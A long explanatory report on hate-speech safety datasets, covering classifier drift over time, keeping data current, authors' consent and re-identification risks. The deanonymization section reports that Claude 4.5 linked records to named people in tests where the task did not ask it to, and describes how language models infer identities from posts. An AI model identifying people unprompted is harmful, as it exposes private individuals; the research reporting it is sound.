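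A chronological split imitates that situation by training the filter on earlier texts and testing it on later ones. All 100 comments go into the test, so the filter has to classify them without any examples of the slur in its training data.

Jin and colleagues tried both kinds of split on five datasets. They kept the share of abusive posts the same in training and test data, so a change in that share couldn't affect the result. The F1 scores below are averages for the abusive and harmless classes, from RoBERTa on the English data and BERT on the rest (both are small language models that the team trained on each dataset):

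| Dataset | Period covered | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, abusive or hateful | 10 days | 0.885 | 0.880 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 0.734 | 0.727 |
| Italian tweets about immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 26 months | 0.749 | 0.651 |
| English tweets, sexist or racist | 33 months | 0.833 | 0.663 |
| Chinese Weibo comments, sexist | 8 years | 0.775 | 0.768 |

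The drop of 0.17 in the fourth row doesn't seem to come from the later tweets being harder to classify. Jin and colleagues also tested a general chatbot model that they hadn't trained on the dataset, and it scored 0.07 higher on the later tweets than on the random sample. But some of the drop may have little to do with slang, because a few accounts wrote most of the hateful tweets in the dataset, and a chronological split makes it harder for a classifier to recognise those accounts.

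The Chinese dataset is a clear exception. Jin and colleagues suggest that it aged well because it covers only sexism, so fewer topics come and go. If that's right, a dataset about attacks on foreigners may age faster, because those attacks follow the news.

For data that does age, recent examples are more useful than additional old ones. *Time of your hate* (Florio, Basile and Patti, 2020) found that an Italian classifier was highly sensitive to the time between its training and test data. It performed better with fewer labelled posts when they came from a suitable time window. A developer who can label only 10,000 posts should therefore probably choose recent ones.

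A chronological split can also mislead if all the posts come from a single scrape, because moderators had less time to remove abusive posts from the test period.

Tan and colleagues used a time-based split for LionGuard 2. On the resulting test set, LionGuard 2 scored an F1 of 0.770 and the first LionGuard 0.537. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of three or four years of drift, because the two filters also have different harm categories, training data and embedding models. More than half of the test texts (7,058 of 13,307) are chatbot-style rewrites, a form absent from the first LionGuard's training data. The forum comments for both filters also came from the same 2020–2023 collection. The first LionGuard's split ignored dates, so some of the test comments may have been in its training data.

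A cleaner experiment would train a classifier with LionGuard 2's design on comments from 2020 and 2021, then test it separately on comments from 2022 and 2023, using the same labelling rules for all four years. Tan and colleagues can retrain their classifier in under two minutes, so the experiment would also take little computing time.

### Hatevolution: scores that fall from year to year

Di Bonaventura and colleagues examined drift in 20 existing models, without training any of them on the test data. They used two tests, one on changes over several years and one on new words.

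The first test used English Reddit comments from the Singapore Online Attack dataset, which Janosch Haber and colleagues published in 2023. Each model labelled comments from 2017 to 2022 as respectful or toxic, and the team calculated F1 for each year. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. Most of the other models also got worse at detecting hateful posts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues argue that models rely too much on older associations between words and fail to recognise newer ones.

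But the mix of posts changed too. One of the models, FLAN-T5-small, labelled every post harmless, so its F1 on harmless posts depends only on the share that were harmless. Its scores imply that about half of the 2017 posts were hateful, compared with 29% in 2022. When a smaller share of posts is hateful, a filter's precision falls, and therefore its F1, even if it is no worse at judging a given post.

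Using those shares, one can work out GPT-4o's error rates from its published scores:

| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that were hateful | 50% | 29% |
| Hateful posts that GPT-4o caught | 80% | 81% |
| Harmless posts that GPT-4o flagged | 30% | 36% |
| F1 on hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o detected about the same share of hateful posts in both years. If its error rates had stayed at their 2017 levels, the change in the mix of posts alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.63, which accounts for most of the fall. The rest comes from extra false alarms, which may be due to chance because the 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o classified newer slang less accurately.

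The test also couldn't show how GPT-4o handles slang newer than its training data, which runs to October 2023. All of the slang in these comments may already be in that data.

In the second test, Di Bonaventura and colleagues looked at new words directly by pairing each of 341 Reddit sentences with a copy in which a word coined or given a new meaning between 2020 and 2023 replaced an ordinary one. The replacement was meant to preserve the sentence's meaning, so a model's label should have stayed the same. Six of the 20 models each changed more than 10% of their labels. GPT-4o changed 9.4%, and Jigsaw's Perspective API, which had the best F1 on these sentences, changed 2.9%.

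A low rate isn't always a good sign, because a model that calls everything harmless never changes its label. The new words also included terms such as "doomscrolling" and "long covid", which aren't slurs. The test is therefore better evidence of whether unfamiliar words change a model's label than of whether the model would recognise a new insult.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues then compared the models' rankings on these two tests with their rankings on four static benchmarks, including HateCheck. Seven of the eight correlations were negative, ranging from −0.07 to −0.31, and the other was 0.19. All eight 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the results don't establish that models with good benchmark scores cope worse with change. The intervals for the first test make a strong positive correlation unlikely, so a good HateCheck score is poor evidence that a model will do well across the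 years.

### Do newer models understand new slang?

Carpenter and colleagues tested models on slang that none of them could have learned. They took 160 tweets, half of them about opioids, that contained terms such as "smack" and "blues", and replaced each term with the name of a Pokémon. GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then had to pick out the opioid tweets from context. On average, they found 59% of the opioid tweets, and 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. With the original slang, each model had classified at least 90% of the tweets correctly.

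These models can work out unfamiliar slang fairly often, but they still miss many cases. Hateful slang may be harder to work out than drug slang, because a tweet about opioids often mentions doses, dealers or highs, while an insult may come with no clue beyond the word itself.

Wang, Lu and colleagues, who tested the most recent models in these studies, used 3,001 Chinese internet buzzwords, 14% of them harmful. They gave each model a buzzword by itself and asked whether its usual online meaning was harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 of 0.66 on the harmful words. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 0.57 with English instructions and 0.59 with Chinese ones. Labelling every word harmful would have scored 0.25.

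Words that rely on similar sounds were among the hardest. GPT-5.5 correctly explained "4000+" as a curse when asked for its meaning, but labelled it harmless when asked about harm. More recent training data might not have prevented this error, because the model could already explain the slang.

The buzzwords have no dates, so these scores can't show whether models do worse on newer ones. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026), a test of English queer slang, also leaves comparing established and recent terms to future work. It found that models explained a term better when they saw it in a sentence, so the Chinese scores may underestimate how well models would do with whole posts.

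### Keeping a dataset up to date

An update procedure starts with recording the date of every post. Without dates, a developer can't split the data chronologically or tell whether someone wrote a word before it became an insult. A comment about gammon from 2005 should keep its harmless label, even if the word is often abusive now.

The next requirement is a rolling test set. Every three months, for example, the developer collects new posts, has local speakers label them, and tests the current filter on the labeled posts before adding them to its training data. The next quarter's posts become the new test set.

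The test needs enough harmful posts to give a clear result. If 1% of posts are harmful, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about 20 harmful ones. For a filter that catches 80% of harmful posts, the rate measured on those 20 would typically be off by about 9 percentage points. With 200 harmful posts, the typical error falls to about 3 points, so it is worth adding some extra harmful posts to the sample. The developer should track the share of harmful posts caught and the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged, because F1 also changes with the mix of posts, as it did for GPT-4o.

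Local speakers should also review terms that have recently become more frequent. A program can compare the past quarter's word counts with the previous year's and list these terms with several example posts for each. This would find a new word such as "ceca", but it could miss a common word such as "curry" that has gained a second meaning without becoming much more frequent.

Ali and colleagues used another method that could help with such words. Their program suggested words that appear in similar contexts to known slurs, and reviewers then checked the suggestions. This expanded a list of 749 words to 1,433, but the reviewers rejected 36% of the suggestions. Some of the accepted words also look doubtful, such as "sigma", whose example, "typical sigma behavior", doesn't seem hateful. Reviewers need to know how people on the forum use a word.

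Language models can also help find new terms. Carpenter and colleagues note that even a model that catches only a few uses of a new term may alert researchers to it, who can then search for the rest.

If language models label the new posts, as they did for LionGuard, the developer should first add confirmed terms to the models' slang list so that the models don't mark new slurs as harmless.

It also helps to decide in advance what will trigger retraining. One sensible trigger is a fall of about 8 percentage points in the share of harmful posts caught, which is probably more than chance if each quarterly test includes 200 such posts. Others are a confirmed new slur that the filter usually misses, or an event that creates a new target, such as an election or a pandemic. A supplier's model update can also force retraining. LionGuard 2 depends on an OpenAI embedding model, and Tan and colleagues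 say an update to it may require them to retrain. They plan to monitor the system continuously and retrain it as local needs change. Most of the cost of retraining will be in collecting and labelling posts, because the computing is nearly free.

Guardrails that take a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, let a developer add a new term quickly, without retraining, but this is unreliable. When Chance and Chang added explanations of reclaimed language to their prompts, four systems improved and two got worse. ShieldGemma, one of the four, improved because it became more lenient towards both reclaimed and derogatory uses, which raises the risk of missing real abuse. Policy changes therefore need to go through the rolling test as well.

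All of this requires continuing access to new posts, which a single scrape can't provide. Di Bonaventura and colleagues warn that their yearly test will be hard to repeat because social media posts are difficult to collect continuously, and platforms' terms may restrict such collection. But a few thousand posts per quarter would be enough for the tests, compared with the 8.9 million comments that GovTech collected, so a lasting agreement with one forum may be more useful than a huge archive that ends in 2023.

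## Did the authors agree to this use?

A developer could get a steady supply of new posts through an agreement with one forum, but the company that runs the forum would sign it, not the users who wrote the posts. Those users were talking to each other, and few can have expected their posts to be used to train a classifier.

### Why ethics boards often exempt public posts

Informed consent means that people freely agree to take part in research after learning what it involves, and can later withdraw. American researchers usually trace this requirement to the Belmont Report. A national commission wrote the report in the 1970s after the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The report bases consent on respect for persons, one of its three principles. The other two are beneficence, which means limiting harm and increasing benefit, and justice, which means dividing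 the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

American universities that take federal money must have an ethics board, and the board first asks whether a project counts as research on human subjects. A project counts if the researchers intervene or interact with people, or if they obtain identifiable private information. Copying a public forum involves no contact, and boards often don't regard a post that anybody can read as private, so many boards exempt such projects or never review them.

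The decision on whether a project is exempt from ethics review determines which paperwork it needs. Gliniecka (2023), in *The ethics of publicly available data research*, observes that some researchers start collecting data as soon as they have an exemption, and argues that their ethical duties continue throughout the project. The exemption depends on whether a post was public, so the same rule applies to a post about a noodle stall and a post about a psychotic episode.

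Ethical approval may not satisfy the people who wrote the posts. A British team that analysed posts from the subreddit r/schizophrenia said in its 2024 paper that it had ethical approval. But the subreddit required moderators to approve all research, and nobody had contacted them. The team retracted the paper after complaints, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* A moderator explained that the intrusion was worse because speaking even semi-anonymously is hard for someone who struggles with paranoia.

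People who post in public know that strangers can read what they write, and this is the obvious defence for using their posts. In *Evaluating Peer Online Forums to Support Health*, an account of a study of British mental health forums, Lobban, Caton and colleagues (2025) cite the objection that not expecting privacy is different from agreeing to any later use. They also reject consent buried in terms and conditions that people must accept to use the forum, because nobody gives it freely.

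### What changes when a post leaves the forum

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, proposed in 2004, helps explain what the public-or-private test misses. People share information in settings with their own norms about who should learn what, and moving the information elsewhere can break those norms even if it was never secret. In its later form, the theory describes any flow of information by its subject, sender and recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared.

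Suppose a Filipino nurse writes on a support forum that a colleague keeps calling her a slur, and she quotes the slur. A developer then copies her post into a safety dataset.

| | On the support forum | In the safety dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The nurse and her colleague | The same people |
| Sender | The nurse | The developer |
| Recipient | Members and other visitors | Annotators, a classifier, and perhaps anyone who downloads the data |
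| Type of information | A personal account of abuse | A text labelled harmful or harmless |
| Terms | Members offer support, and she can edit or delete the post | The developer keeps a copy, and she doesn't know |

Only the subject of the post is still the same. The label could be the worst change, because a careless annotator may see the slur and mark the post as hateful. Training a filter on the nurse's complaint about abuse would then make it block other people who complain about abuse.

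In Nissenbaum's theory, breaking a setting's norms counts against a new use of information, but the use can still be justified if it serves the setting's purposes and wider moral values at least as well as the old one. A filter that kept the slur off the support forum might meet this test, but selling the post to an advertiser wouldn't. The same copying breaks fewer norms on a rowdy general board such as Eat-Drink-Man-Woman, where people write for an audience of strangers.

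The theory needs somebody to establish what a forum's norms are, and developers are poorly placed to guess them.

### What users say when someone asks

The best-known survey is about Twitter. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes ran it in July 2016 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks, and published it in 2018. They received 368 usable responses and reported on the 268 people who mainly used a public account.

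About 61% of the Twitter users Fiesler and Proferes surveyed had not known that researchers use tweets, and 65% thought researchers should not be able to do so without permission. But when asked whether they would let a university researcher use one of their own tweets, 53% said they would agree, 14% said they would refuse, and 33% said it would depend. Many people therefore seem to object more to not being asked than to the research itself.

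Their comfort also varied greatly with the details:

| How would you feel if a study used one of your tweets and... | Somewhat or very uncomfortable |
|---|---|
| a program analysed it and no researcher read it | 17% |
| researchers analysed it along with millions of others | 21% |
| the paper quoted it anonymously | 26% |
| researchers read it | 37% |
| researchers analysed it along with only a few dozen others | 47% |
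| the paper quoted it with your username | 56% |
| you had posted it publicly but later deleted it | 64% |
| nobody informed you at all | 67% |

A scraped safety dataset meets conditions at both ends of this table. It is large and mostly read by machines, which bothered few people, but nobody tells the people who wrote the posts, which bothered most. Fiesler and Proferes asked about each condition separately, so their survey doesn't show how people would weigh them together.

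About 93% of the respondents were in the United States, and the questions were about academic research. People may feel differently about use by a company, and some respondents objected to others profiting from their ideas. The published figures exclude the 100 respondents who mainly used protected accounts, who were less favourable overall.

A request for real data gives a better idea of what people will do. In *Who consents to sharing their tweets with researchers?*, Gaughan, Cernat and colleagues combined six election surveys in five countries. Of 7,891 respondents who used X (formerly Twitter), 5,632 (71%) agreed to link their accounts to their survey answers. In the United States, the share fell from 73% in 2020 to 64% in 2024. All of them had already chosen to answer a survey, so a stranger who messages forum users should expect a lower rate.

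Attitudes to AI training are harder to quantify, because much of the evidence comes from interviews and complaints. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, describes "reluctant data contributors", who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had the information and the choice. Some interviewees knew what was happening to their data and felt powerless to stop it. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) collects social media comments about harms from AI. One commenter had just found out that two years of users' posts had gone into training through a platform's partnership with an AI company. Another complained that a platform demanded screenshots of a model revealing their personal information before it would let them opt out.

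Many people probably don't know enough to complain. The researcher Sarah Gilbert said in 2024 that the vast majority have no idea anyone is using their data, according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit, Stack Overflow*.

None of this evidence shows what percentage of people would agree to their posts being used for safety filters. The complaints are mainly about AI training in general, and people might object less to a classifier that detects racial abuse. In the Twitter survey, 57% of respondents said the subject of a study would change how they felt about it.

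### Precautions that don't carry over to datasets

Researchers who don't ask for consent often try to reduce harm in other ways. *Remember the Human* (Fiesler, Zimmer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 134 papers that used Reddit data and discussed ethics. It found recurring concerns about privacy, vulnerable groups and unintended consequences. It also found methods that researchers had chosen for ethical reasons, as well as gaps.

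Those 134 papers come from the more conscientious end of the field, because the review excluded papers that didn't discuss ethics. A broader 2021 review led by Proferes covered 727 Reddit studies. Only 13.9% mentioned an ethics board or something similar, according to Retraction Watch. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (Reagle, 2023) reports that about 28.5% quoted users directly, 9.4% printed identifiable usernames, and only 2.5% tried to disguise their quotations.

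Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) give a good example of careful current practice in *What Parents Can See*, which cites Fiesler and colleagues' guidance. They analysed 1,628 Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions, with approval from their ethics board. They did not seek consent, which they considered impracticable at that scale and which would also have meant contacting people, many of them minors, about sensitive disclosures. Instead, they paraphrased every excerpt and printed no usernames. They decided to release the posts' identifiers but not the texts or labels, because a labelled collection would make it easier to profile individual teenagers.

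These precautions suit a paper that quotes a few posts, but they would make a safety dataset much less useful. A filter has to learn the exact spelling of "knn" or "ceca", so developers can't paraphrase the training texts. Other developers also want the labels, which are the expensive part of the dataset. A developer can still remove usernames and restrict access, though removing usernames may not hide the authors. Even if every precaution worked and limited the harm, the posts would still be used without permission.

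### Is deleting a post a withdrawal of consent?

Deleting a post is close to withdrawing consent, even for someone who never gave it, and it is common. Reagle took 1,000 submissions from March 2022 in each of several groups of subreddits and checked them in August. Authors had deleted 43–54% of those on three advice subreddits, 32% on subreddits about subjects such as addiction and depression, and 20% on technology subreddits. He counted only submissions, which open a thread and tend to be more revealing than the comments below them, so LionGuard's comments may be deleted less often.

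Reagle also interviewed 30 users, most of whom had recently deleted a post. Ten deleted because they feared exposure or wanted the post off their profile. Nine had got their answer or no longer had the problem, four had changed their minds or calmed down, and four felt attacked or misunderstood. Most of those who discussed surviving copies weren't worried, as long as nobody could easily connect the copies to them. But only about 7% of the people he contacted replied, and those most anxious about exposure may have been the least likely to talk to a stranger.

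So deletion often isn't a refusal, but a developer can't tell which deletions are refusals. It seems sensible to treat every deletion by an author as a withdrawal, because dropping a post removes only one example from the dataset, while keeping it may preserve something its author was desperate to remove. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert left author-deleted comments out of their collection because everyone they consulted felt that these were different from comments removed by moderators.

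The rule can remove examples that are useful for safety work. If someone posts a slur and deletes it after the target has read it, the dataset will lose that example.

Reagle advises researchers to use only messages whose authors have had time to delete them. On the subreddits he watched, deletions had slowed to a few a day by day 40. A developer who collects posts live could therefore check them again after about six weeks, drop those their authors had deleted, and keep those moderators had removed. Later deletions are harder to honour, because deleting a post from the dataset doesn't remove its effect on a classifier already trained on it. But a small classifier such as LionGuard 2 takes little compute to retrain, so its developers could remove newly deleted posts at each update.

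### Opt-outs, notices, moderators and assemblies

Lobban and colleagues tried several ways of asking, because their forums had different rules. Together with the r/schizophrenia case and a proposal for collective decisions, their study allows a rough comparison:

| Method | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Optional consent at sign-up | Each user | Covered 53% of one forum's data |
| Emailed request for consent | Each user who answers | About 4.8% consented |
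| Public notice, with removal by email | Each user who sees the notice | Nobody asked for removal |
| Opt-out tag beside the username | Each user who adds it | Nobody used it |
| Approval by moderators | Moderators | Users endorsed the rule in a poll |
| Consent assembly | A group of users and non-users | Refused, in a hypothetical case |

The first three rows come from mental health forums in one country, and the gap between them is too large to reflect opinions alone. Many people who got the email had presumably left the forum or never opened the message. Likewise, users may have stayed silent after the public notice because they were content or because they hadn't seen it. One user did write that the study's website was very reassuring.

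Defaults have similar effects on websites. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked about 3.4 million sites in five European countries for machine-readable signals that refuse AI training. Where a platform set the refusal by default, 60–95% of its sites had one. Where owners had to switch it on themselves, at most 2.1% did. A missing signal therefore doesn't show that the owner agreed to AI training. On a forum, the site's owner or software supplier also makes this choice, and the people who write the posts have no part in it.

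Optional consent at sign-up seems the best of the individual methods, since it reaches everyone who joins. Forum owners may resist it. One refused to add the option for Lobban and colleagues because it feared fewer people would join. The study's public advisers thought the option would build trust and increase sign-ups, but nobody has tested who is right.

Moderators can respond to a request on behalf of a whole board within days, and they know which threads are sensitive. But their authority over members' posts is doubtful unless the members gave it to them. After the dispute on r/schizophrenia, the moderators polled users, who voted to keep the approval rule. That vote gives the moderators' decisions some legitimacy, although people who joined later or didn't vote had no say.

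*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes consent assemblies, in which a group learns about a proposed use of data, hears arguments and decides for everyone. Non-users take part because other people's uploads can involve them. In one hypothetical case, an assembly refuses to let a company train image generators on old social media pictures because users couldn't have foreseen this technology when they agreed. An assembly could also attach conditions, such as allowing the texts to be used for a hate speech filter but not published. An assembly would be slow and expensive for a single dataset, but more reasonable for a large forum that expects many requests.

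### The Bluesky dataset of November 2024

On 26 November 2024, Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at the AI platform Hugging Face, uploaded a million posts from the social network Bluesky. He had collected them from a public feed of new posts. Silicon Republic (*Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face*, 2024) reported that he described the data as intended for machine learning research and experiments with social media data. 404 Media reported that the dataset also recorded who had written each post and when.

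Hundreds of people replied angrily. In *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on the dataset's page, the user tigeryfan claimed that Bluesky's terms forbade such scraping without consent and complained that there was no way to opt out. The maintainer answered that he had removed all the data for now. In *Discussion about dataset removal*, another user asked whether he had approval from each person in the dataset, and what would happen if one of them didn't want their posts used to improve Bluesky.

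Van Strien apologised on Bluesky within hours of the upload. He wrote that he had wanted to support tool development for the platform, but that his approach "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection" (quoted in Neowin's *Bluesky may not train AI on your posts, but others can*).

*A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* describes reactions that included accusations of theft, calls for legal action and death threats, but a few hundred furious replies can't show what most Bluesky users thought.

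The withdrawal did little to keep the posts out of datasets. Other people soon published larger collections, one with almost 300 million posts, according to 404 Media. The protest swayed only the one person who was willing to listen, and it may have discouraged others from announcing their datasets openly.

### Abusers will not volunteer

The strongest argument for collecting posts without consent is that a consent rule would remove the posts a filter needs. Suppose 50 of a forum's 1,000 authors are abusive. A developer asks every author for permission, and 40% of the ordinary authors agree but only 5% of the abusive ones do.

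- Ordinary authors who consent: 950 × 0.40 = 380
- Abusive authors who consent: 50 × 0.05 = 2.5
- Abusive share of the consenting authors: 2.5 / 382.5 ≈ 0.65%

Refusals distort the data in the same way as removals by moderators, so the same formula applies. With 95% of abusive authors and 60% of the others missing, abusive authors fall from 5% of the forum to about 0.65% of the sample.

Counting each abusive volunteer eight times would restore the 5%, but the dataset would still contain only the two or three abusers who agreed to sign a form. They may be unusually mild, or unusually proud of their behavior. The developer would have to ask 20,000 authors to find 50 abusers who agree.

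Even fewer conversations would remain intact. If people decided independently, an ordinary post and an abusive reply to it would both be available only 2% of the time (0.40 × 0.05). Many replies make little sense without the post they answer, so annotators would struggle to label the few that remained.

The 5% is a guess. If a fifth of the abusive authors agreed, their share would be about 2.6%, a much smaller loss. Gaughan and colleagues found that people who agreed to link their X accounts were on average younger, less worried about privacy, and more frequent posters about politics. They didn't measure abusiveness, and people who post often about politics might well be more abusive than average. Still, people who know that their posts are abusive seem very unlikely to agree to help train a filter against them.

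A strict consent rule also raises a moral problem, because it lets someone who writes a slur veto a tool that protects the people it targets, who never agreed to the abuse. Chandrasekharan and Gilbert reasoned similarly about the removed comments in their study. After talking to their ethics board and colleagues, they decided that the insight into how communities govern themselves outweighed the risks, provided they reduced those risks. They did not link the comments to their authors or subreddits.

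### What the benefit to targets does not justify

This argument is convincing for abusive posts, but these are a small part of a forum dataset, even an enriched one such as LionGuard's. Most of the other posts presumably come from people who have done nothing to lose their say in how their posts are used. A developer could ask those people for consent and scrape only the abuse, but then the harmless and harmful texts would come from different sources, and the classifier might learn to detect the source instead of the harm. This is a technical reason to collect harmless posts in the same way as abusive ones. It is a weaker justification than protecting people from abuse, so the developer has more reason to honour deletions and opt-outs.

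The benefit to targets also comes mainly from the working filter, which a developer can train on a private copy of the texts. Publishing the texts is valuable because it lets outsiders check the labels and build better filters, but then nobody can recall the copies. Access on request is a compromise. For example, the Hugging Face account usermodsky offers Bluesky posts sorted by moderation label, including one for intolerance, to people who agree to share their contact information. This discourages casual misuse but doesn't require the authors' consent.

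Each new use also needs its own justification. Lobban and colleagues warn of "function creep", in which researchers use data for purposes beyond the one originally approved. People who would let their posts train a hate speech filter may object if the same posts help an employer screen applicants or train a chatbot to produce hate speech on request. Lobban's team made one of the forum study's investigators responsible for checking any future use against the existing approval. The developer of a safety dataset could do the same and list the permitted uses in the dataset's licence.

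Finally, an author can't consent on behalf of the people a post attacks. GovTech selected threads using a list that included the names of people who had been in the news. If someone on HardwareZone spread a sexual rumour about one of them, publishing the comment in a dataset would spread it further. That person couldn't delete the comment or use an opt-out for authors, because they didn't write it.

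Developers can remove the names of people who were insulted before sharing the texts, and often should, since training a filter rarely requires them. Slurs against groups have to stay in the data so that the filter can learn to detect them. People in the targeted group may want such a filter and still dislike seeing thousands of examples in a public file. Consulting them before publication would make more sense than seeking consent from the people who wrote the abuse.

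## Can the authors be identified?

Deleting usernames before sharing a safety dataset doesn't make the posts anonymous. Other people may still re-identify a post, or link it back to its account or author, by searching for its exact wording, combining details from several posts, or comparing the writing with that of other accounts.

### Searching for the exact words

Of the ways to identify an author, searching for the quotation takes the least skill. In *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, Reagle (2022) collected 22 research reports that quoted Reddit users while trying to hide the users' identities. Three quoted them verbatim, and 19 claimed to have reworded the quotations. Using three search services, he found original posts for all 3 verbatim reports and 11 of the 19 reworded ones. He located the sources of 38 of the 41 verbatim quotations and roughly 53 of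 the 135 reworded ones.

Many of the reworded quotations had barely changed. In one report, the only change to a twenty-word phrase was an added adjective. Other reports kept unusual words, or named the subreddit and the year, which left few posts to search through. Disguises worked better in reports that drew on a dozen or more subreddits.

Reagle didn't try to identify anyone, but anyone who finds a post can see the username and look up whatever else that person has written under it. For four of the reports, he found posts that their authors had since deleted.

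One person did the searches by hand, so the rates are rough. Search tools have also changed. Reddit extended its search to comments in 2022 and ended general access to Pushshift a year later. Still, a safety dataset exposes posters more than most of these reports do, because it contains thousands of verbatim posts and its documentation often names the boards and years they came from. Foo and Khoo, for example, name one HardwareZone board, three subreddits and a four-year period.

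### Combining details from several posts

Language models can infer personal information from details that people mention in passing. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether nine models could infer eight attributes, including age, location, occupation and income, from the comments of 520 Reddit profiles, with about eleven comments per profile. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and using the models took about 1/100 of the money and 1/240 of the time that human labelling did. GPT-4 inferred that one commuter lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with the city.

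A model's answer counted as right if it matched the researchers' own reading of the profile, which the users never confirmed. The researchers also chose subreddits where people were likely to reveal such attributes.

Language models can also work out a person's name from their attributes. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to a language model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 users (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

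People who link to their LinkedIn pages probably reveal more in their posts than people who want to stay hidden, so 67% is too high for an ordinary forum. Lermen and colleagues partly avoided this problem by splitting 5,000 Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later half, at least a year apart. Their system searched for each user's later half among 10,000 candidates. It matched about a third of the users when they set it so that 99% of its matches were correct. But two halves of one account are more alike than two accounts that somebody deliberately keeps separate.

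In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could identify people from real records in which they hadn't identified themselves. From AOL search logs leaked in 2006, they selected 40 search histories that each repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or niche interests. A model with web access named 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public evidence. In a separate test with constructed records, Claude 4.5 linked records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases where the task didn't ask it to.

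The evidence on writing style is less clear. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether an attacker could recognise people from their chatbot prompts. The attacker linked at least one conversation to its author for 50–75% of users in a collection of coding sessions, but for only about 10% in a collection of general chats. These results are for a false acceptance rate of 10%, which would produce many wrong matches in a search through thousands of people. The attacker compared numerical representations of whole texts, which can reflect subject matter as well as style.

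Most of these methods work better with several posts by the same person, so it matters how a dataset records authors. Developers can use the account names to put all of each author's posts in either the training or the test data, then delete the names without replacing them with a code that links each person's posts. If outsiders need such a code, it should be random. Lermen and colleagues recount that Economics Job Market Rumors, an anonymous forum for economists, generated its usernames in a way that let researchers recover the IP addresses behind 66% of posts.

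### Why local forums carry more risk

Suppose someone mentions three unrelated facts about themselves, which are true of 2%, 3% and 1% of people. About 6 people in a million fit all three. That leaves 1,500 candidates in a country of 250 million, but only 24 in a city of 4 million. If a reader knows that the person is one of 20,000 who post on a certain board, probably nobody else on the board fits.

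How much detail people reveal seems to matter more than the number of candidates. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, cutting the pool from 89,000 candidates to 1,000 raised the share they identified only from 55% to 68%. In another test, which matched people's posts across film communities, they identified 3% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned at least ten. Local forums are risky on both counts, because the population is small and people talk about their estate, school or bus route. Singlish itself suggests the country, and Staab and colleagues found that anonymisation tools left regional slang in place.

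Strangers may find it harder to identify people on a local forum if little else about them is online. But in a small community, a colleague or relative is most likely to recognise a post, and can do so without searching online. Everyone on the ward could recognise the nurse who wrote about a colleague's slurs.

The harm from being identified depends on what the posts reveal. Ko and colleagues point out that once a search history has a name attached, questions about health, legal trouble or a family crisis become part of that person's record. Posts about sexuality or religion carry similar risks, and LionGuard 2's training data includes posts from r/SuicideWatch. Someone could also use a "hateful" label against a post's author, even if the annotator had misread the post. Reagle notes that people can be harmed even if nobody learns their real names, for instance if harassment forces them to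 abandon a pseudonym they have used for years.

Some authors are probably children. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, used a language model to identify Reddit posts by 13- to 17-year-olds about AI companions. In an evaluation on 1,000 posts, 95% of the posts it picked were by teenagers in this age group, but it found only 74% of the teenagers' posts. A developer who used it to remove minors' posts from a dataset would therefore miss about a quarter of them.

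### What each protection stops, and what it costs

| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking names | Looking up a username or a name in the text | Exact wording and personal details | Little, unless the name is part of the abuse |
| Paraphrasing | Many searches for exact wording | Personal details | Slang, spelling and tone |
| Releasing only post identifiers | Getting deleted posts from the site | Every post still online, with its username | A dataset that shrinks |
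| Releasing a model | Reading the posts directly | Any text the model has memorised | Outsiders can't check the labels |
| Controlled access | Anonymous downloads | Misuse by approved users | Delays, staff and money |

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how well several changes to a text protect its author. They had a language model write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on the subreddit r/IAmA. They then altered 143 of the interviews and had twelve model set-ups, most of them with web search, try to name the person:

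| Change to the text | Characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Names masked and text paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Identifying passages redacted | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

The first figure is high because Wen and Li only used interviews that at least one set-up had already solved. They had also removed personal names at the start, so little was left to mask, and masking would probably help more on raw posts. But the best model, Kimi K3, identified 85% of the people after masking. Developers can't rely on AI companies to block such attempts, because Kimi K3's weights are openly available and anyone with enough computing power can run it. Wen and Li warn that their results aren't estimates of the risk to the general population, because everyone in the test had a public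 presence online.

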